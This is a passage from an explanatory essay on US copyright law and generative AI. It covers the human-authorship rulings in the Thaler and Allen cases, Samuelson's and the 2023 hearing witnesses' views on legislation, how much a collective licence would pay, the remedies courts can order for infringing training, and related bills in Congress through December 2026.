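Copyright law already has two answers to Issa. Purely machine-made songs have no copyright, and a songwriter who has never heard a song has not copied it. The first answer depends on knowing whether a machine made the song, and Samuelson warned in both columns that officials generally cannot tell AI output from human work. The Copyright Office requires applicants to identify AI-generated material and disclaim authorship of it, but she thought it unclear whether the Office would punish those who lie. Her preference for giving rights to the user would not help Issa either, because the user would be the person flooding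 the market. The human authorship requirement would have to stop the claim.

### The law as of December 2026

The Copyright Office's January 2025 report is the fullest official account of the rules. About half of the more than 10,000 comments the Office had received on AI addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The Office concluded that purely AI-generated material cannot be, but that human authors keep the copyright in their own contributions, including a creative selection or arrangement of AI output. According to Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*, the Office considered existing law adequate and expected the courts to provide more guidance.

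Kangxin's *Why the US Copyright Office’s AI Copyrightability Report is dysfunctional* argues that the report's reasoning is circular because the Office treats the tool as the creator and then denies protection on the ground that a tool cannot be an author. It also notes that the Office registered an AI-generated image by the company Invoke immediately after the report. That registration need not contradict the report, which allows protection for human selection and arrangement.

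The simpler question is whether a machine can be an author, and the courts have said no. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image from a system he calls the Creativity Machine. A federal trial court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in 2023, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., did the same on 18 March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Declining the case left the appeals court's decision in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

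*Thaler v. Perlmutter* has little bearing on users who claim to be authors themselves. Samuelson wrote in 2025 that Thaler's application had claimed authorship through a prompt, but Moruzzi writes in *Big Tech is wrong* that the form named the Creativity Machine as the sole author. If so, the application raised the question of whether a machine can be an author, not how much prompting makes a user an author.

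Jason Allen's case raises that second question. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and the picture won first place at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that he applied for registration without mentioning AI, but the Office already knew of the picture from the competition. The Office refused to register it, and he sued in September 2024. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* describes his argument that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera and that *Burrow-Giles* protects people who use such tools. Damle discussed a very similar argument with Fitzgerald.

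In January 2026, the Office asked the court to reject the claim. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, it argued that Allen was claiming expression Midjourney created. The case was still pending before Judge William Martinez in Colorado on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared. A search found no ruling by early December, though it may have missed a recent one. If Allen wins, extensive prompting could make a user an author, at least in that court. If he loses, he could still protect any changes he made by hand, provided he limits his claim to them.

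## Whether Congress should legislate on AI and copyright

In 2013 Samuelson urged the subcommittee to reform copyright broadly. Since 2023 she has mostly analysed what courts and licensing schemes could do, and by November 2025 she had little hope that Congress would act. No source shows her asking Congress to pass a particular bill on AI and copyright, or advising it to wait for the courts before legislating. The witnesses in May 2023 made more direct requests. Damle and Callison-Burch wanted to preserve fair use for training, while the three artists wanted payment and the right to refuse.

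### Samuelson's statements on reform

Samuelson told the subcommittee in 2013 that she had never been able to read the Copyright Act from start to finish. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, she compared the much-amended statute to a patchwork quilt. She said its complexity had mattered less when the law mainly concerned copyright professionals, but the law now applied to the everyday online activities of hundreds of millions of people.

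Samuelson had started the Copyright Principles Project in 2007 by inviting 20 experts from industry, law firms and universities. Their report discussed 25 possible reforms, some controversial within the group. Samuelson thought the Copyright Office or the courts could carry out some of these without a new statute. Others, including new exceptions for libraries and a way to decide small claims, needed Congress to act.

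She did not discuss AI, but two of her proposals are relevant to it. One was to give copyright owners stronger reasons to register their works, and to let private registries share their records so that users could search them all at once. Owners who did not register would keep their copyright but might lose some remedies. Anyone licensing a large body of training data would need this ownership information.

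The other proposal concerned statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss. The law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Samuelson said this range, combined with almost no guidance on choosing an amount, led to arbitrary awards and discouraged investment in new technology. A jury had ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $1.92 million for sharing music files, when the statutory minimum was $18,000. Samuelson suggested Congress could tie awards to a multiple of the actual loss, or cap them in some kinds of cases, as Canada had done for non-commercial infringers.

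Her later remarks on legislation are brief. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, Samuelson (2024) discussed a lawsuit that asked a court to set up an "AI Council" with power to approve Google's AI products before release. She objected that "it should be up to legislatures to establish regulatory regimes" of that sort, but she was not asking Congress to create such a council. She also expected the outcome of the lawsuits to influence any later copyright legislation, though she was not advising Congress to wait for it.

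She spoke more bluntly in her keynote at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder on 7 November 2025. According to the transcript in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she called Congress "completely dysfunctional" and saw no chance that it would create a compulsory licence for AI training. She said such a licence, which copyright owners cannot refuse, might have been possible "in another era".

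### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

Damle wanted Congress to leave copyright law unchanged. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record of the 2023 hearing, he told Fry that the existing Act was flexible enough for all the questions under discussion. He also opposed a collective licence, which would let developers obtain permission for many owners' works through one organisation. He thought such a scheme would replace fair use with a rigid assumption that training infringes, and would have to cover far more works than any earlier scheme in American law. His objection about fair use applies mainly to a licence that Congress imposes, because a developer can decline a voluntary one and defend the copying in court as fair use.

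The Library Copyright Alliance also said no new statute was needed in its *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (October 2023).

Callison-Burch agreed with Damle about fair use but was more open to legislation. In his written testimony, he asked that any bill revising copyright law include explicit fair use conditions for training. He also suggested that the Copyright Office keep a registry that developers' software could check automatically for works whose owners did not want them used for training. This would require owners to opt out, which Sedlik told Ross was unacceptable because copyright protection is automatic.

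The artists asked for what Irwin called the "Three Cs": consent, credit and compensation. Sedlik wanted developers to get permission in advance and to pay creators directly or through a collective licensing organisation. He also asked for a change to the rules on ownership information embedded in image files. Social media platforms routinely remove this information, but the law forbids removal only when the remover intends to enable or conceal infringement.

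Navarro opposed compulsory licences for AI training, although he already earned money from such licences when satellite radio played his recordings or other singers covered his songs. He said those uses benefited him directly, whereas AI-generated music would supersede his work. He would accept a blanket licence, which covers many works at once, if he could still opt out. His position shows that consent and compensation can conflict, since a compulsory licence would pay him but take away his power to refuse.

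Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, challenged Damle's preference for the courts. She said that when Congress is not clear enough, judges have to work out the answer and end up making policy. Damle replied that courts had long managed to apply fair use to new technologies, such as video recorders. That history shows judges can handle technologies Congress did not foresee, but Lee was asking whether they should decide. A better answer is that Congress itself put fair use into the 1976 Act as an open-ended standard for judges to apply.

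The history Samuelson told in Boulder partly supports both of them. Congress left the dispute over photocopying largely to fair use. A court ruled four to three that a government medical library could copy journal articles for researchers. The Supreme Court then split four to four, which left that ruling in place, though one more vote could have set a national rule on research copying. But Congress did legislate on digital audio tape in 1992, putting a levy on recorders and blank tapes to compensate copyright owners. The computer industry had successfully lobbied to exclude hard drives, so the technology soon bypassed the law.

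Lofgren hoped for a negotiated settlement modelled on the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a single body to license songs to streaming services and pay songwriters. Months before the hearing she had brought creators and AI developers together, and she was disappointed by how little progress they had made. The licence under that Act is compulsory, so copying it would impose the kind of licence Navarro had rejected, though nobody raised this with her. Another problem, which Callison-Burch pointed out, is that streaming services can count how often they play each song, while an AI developer has nothing similar to count.

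The witnesses came closest to agreement on imitation of a person's voice or face. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, played part of a song that used computer-generated imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd and had drawn more than half a million streams on Spotify before its removal. Callison-Burch urged the members to consider a right of publicity. Damle thought copyright was "too blunt an instrument" for the problem and suggested looking at other areas of law. Navarro said there was also a practical difference, since an imitation concerns one identifiable voice while training involves trillions of pieces of data.

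### How much a collective licence would pay

Callison-Burch told Ross that if developers had to pay for training data, everyone would probably get "a check for two cents". He did not say how large a fund he had in mind. If developers paid $1 billion for one trillion words, roughly the amount of text he believed OpenAI had used for GPT-4, the rate would be $0.001 per word. The payment would be $80 for an 80,000-word book, 10 cents for a 100-word post, and two cents for 20 words.

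This calculation assumes that every word has the same value, that every owner can claim, and that running the scheme costs nothing. It also assumes a single payment from one fund, whereas if ten developers each paid $1 billion for the same text, the book would earn $800. The two-cent figure is therefore plausible for someone who has written a few sentences online, but much too low for an author of books, even with a fairly modest fund.

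Changing who can claim makes an even greater difference. If the same $1 billion went only to the owners of 500,000 books, each book would earn $2,000. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also covered a limited group. Rozenshtein and Samuelson put it at about $3,000 a book for roughly half a million books. The settlement shows that a payment per book need not be trivial when the group is limited, but it doesn't set a market price for training, because Anthropic was settling claims over pirated copies and risked a much larger award at trial. Samuelson added that authors might not receive the full amount, since publishers own many of the copyrights.

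Samuelson also told her Boulder audience that the cost of getting 50 cents, or even $50, to everyone could make a payment scheme uneconomic. But she was not persuaded that copying billions of works should excuse a developer from paying when one that copied fewer would have to pay.

In a letter to Issa and Johnson, Baumgarten brought photocopying and collective licensing into the argument with Damle. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells permission to copy published works, became the main source of licences for commercial researchers after a court ruled against the oil company Texaco. This weakens the claim that large-scale copying is impossible to license. According to Samuelson, however, the center never came to license nearly all photocopying, as a federal commission in the 1970s had hoped it would, and courts became more willing to accept educational copying as fair use.

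Samuelson described the idea of a collective licence for AI as attractive, but said "I just don't know how we get there". Her doubts in the Silicon Flatirons transcript are mostly practical:

- Almost everyone has posted something online, so it is unclear whose permission a developer would need.
- Old publishing contracts may not settle whether the author or the publisher can license training.
- Outside music, the United States has few organisations able to run such a licence.
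- Publishers and authors' groups believe they need an exemption from antitrust law before they can set prices together.
- A new licence would favour developers that had already trained for free, the difficulty she had also raised over Reddit.

In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens summarised further objections from Samuelson's UCLA Law Review article. A licence would have to cover every type of content and specify whether one payment allows repeated training. Stephens considered Samuelson a sceptic who had raised almost every conceivable objection. Samuelson's remarks in Boulder suggest that she sympathised with the aim but doubted that anyone could achieve it.

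Some organisations have started collective licensing anyway. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the Swedish music society STIM announced a collective AI licence in September 2025, the Copyright Clearance Center introduced one in the United States, and a British organisation announced another. These organisations can license only the works that owners have entrusted to them, and Samuelson criticised the American ones for not having the rights to all the works a developer would want.

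Issa suggested a way around the problem of tiny payments. Even if nobody could trace a model's value to individual artists, he said, payment for the use of their works could go to the copyright industry as a whole. He compared this to orphan works, whose owners nobody can find, and noted that Congress would have to create the remedy. Samuelson described a European colleague's similar proposal to let developers train on anything but have them pay into a fund to subsidise authors. Both ideas avoid the cost of sending millions of small cheques. However, who gets paid would no longer depend on whose work a developer used, and neither idea would give Navarro a right to refuse.

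### What courts can order if training infringes

Courts can already award a copyright owner damages and the infringer's profits, and order the infringer to stop. Most of the first generative AI lawsuits also asked for statutory damages. Samuelson thought these could bankrupt most developers, though perhaps not companies as large as Microsoft or Meta. For a class of 500,000 books, the ordinary minimum of $750 per work comes to $375 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement comes to $75 billion. Such a wide range gives developers a strong reason to settle, and Congress could narrow it without deciding whether training is fair use.

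Owners can generally claim these sums only if they registered the work before the infringement began. Samuelson noted that news publishers and music companies routinely register their works but that most members of the proposed classes would not qualify. A separate rule against removing copyright notices does not require registration and allows $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The programmers who sued over Copilot used it to estimate damages of more than $9 billion, assuming three violations for each of 1.2 million users. Every judge who had ruled on such claims by February 2024 had dismissed them, in some cases allowing the plaintiffs to try again.

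A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies and the materials used to make them. Four of the 16 complaints that Samuelson counted asked for the destruction of models, and she thought the threat to OpenAI and Microsoft was real. But a model might not itself infringe, even if the developer copied works unlawfully to train it, because models do not generally contain recognisable expression from the works they were trained on. Destroying an openly released model is also impractical once other people have downloaded copies. Judges can refuse to order destruction, and might do so because of the harm to the public or the large investment in the model.

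Courts have similar discretion over orders to stop infringing. On 25 March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee denied music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. A preliminary injunction applies before trial, so the refusal does not rule out a later order if the publishers win.

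Judges can make a developer pay the people who sued, but a licensing scheme that binds everyone else would need Congress. Samuelson wrote in 2024 that it would seem inappropriate for courts to order developers to buy a general licence from an existing organisation, because no organisation had permission from all the affected owners. In Boulder she added that a court-ordered licence could cover only the parties before the court.

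### Congress since the hearing

Congress has passed one relevant law on AI imitation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It does not cover AI training or the cloning of a singer's voice for a song.

The NO FAKES Act would help that singer by creating a federal right to control digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025. Its House sponsors included Moran and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had also questioned the 2023 witnesses. Sag had recommended a national law of this kind to the Senate.

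Several bills would require developers to disclose what they used for training. In April 2024 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who had attended the 2023 hearing, proposed requiring developers to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works were in their training data. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, introduced that November, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. These bills respond to a complaint by both Nadler and Navarro that creators cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Callison-Burch had told Ross that developers commonly keep records of their training data, but he noted in his written testimony that OpenAI no longer disclosed its own.

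In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would allow people to sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent. It would bring the law much closer to what the artists had requested and largely remove the fair use defence that Damle relied on.

No source shows that the NO FAKES Act or any of the bills on training had become law by December 2026. Courts were still deciding training disputes under the general fair use rule that autumn. The executive branch had favoured developers, and Samuelson described the Trump administration as "gung ho" about fair use for AI. The president had also dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, a day after the Office published its report on training, and she challenged the dismissal in court. Samuelson pointed out that members of Congress turn to the Office for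 advice on copyright, so the dispute also affected who would advise them on any bill.
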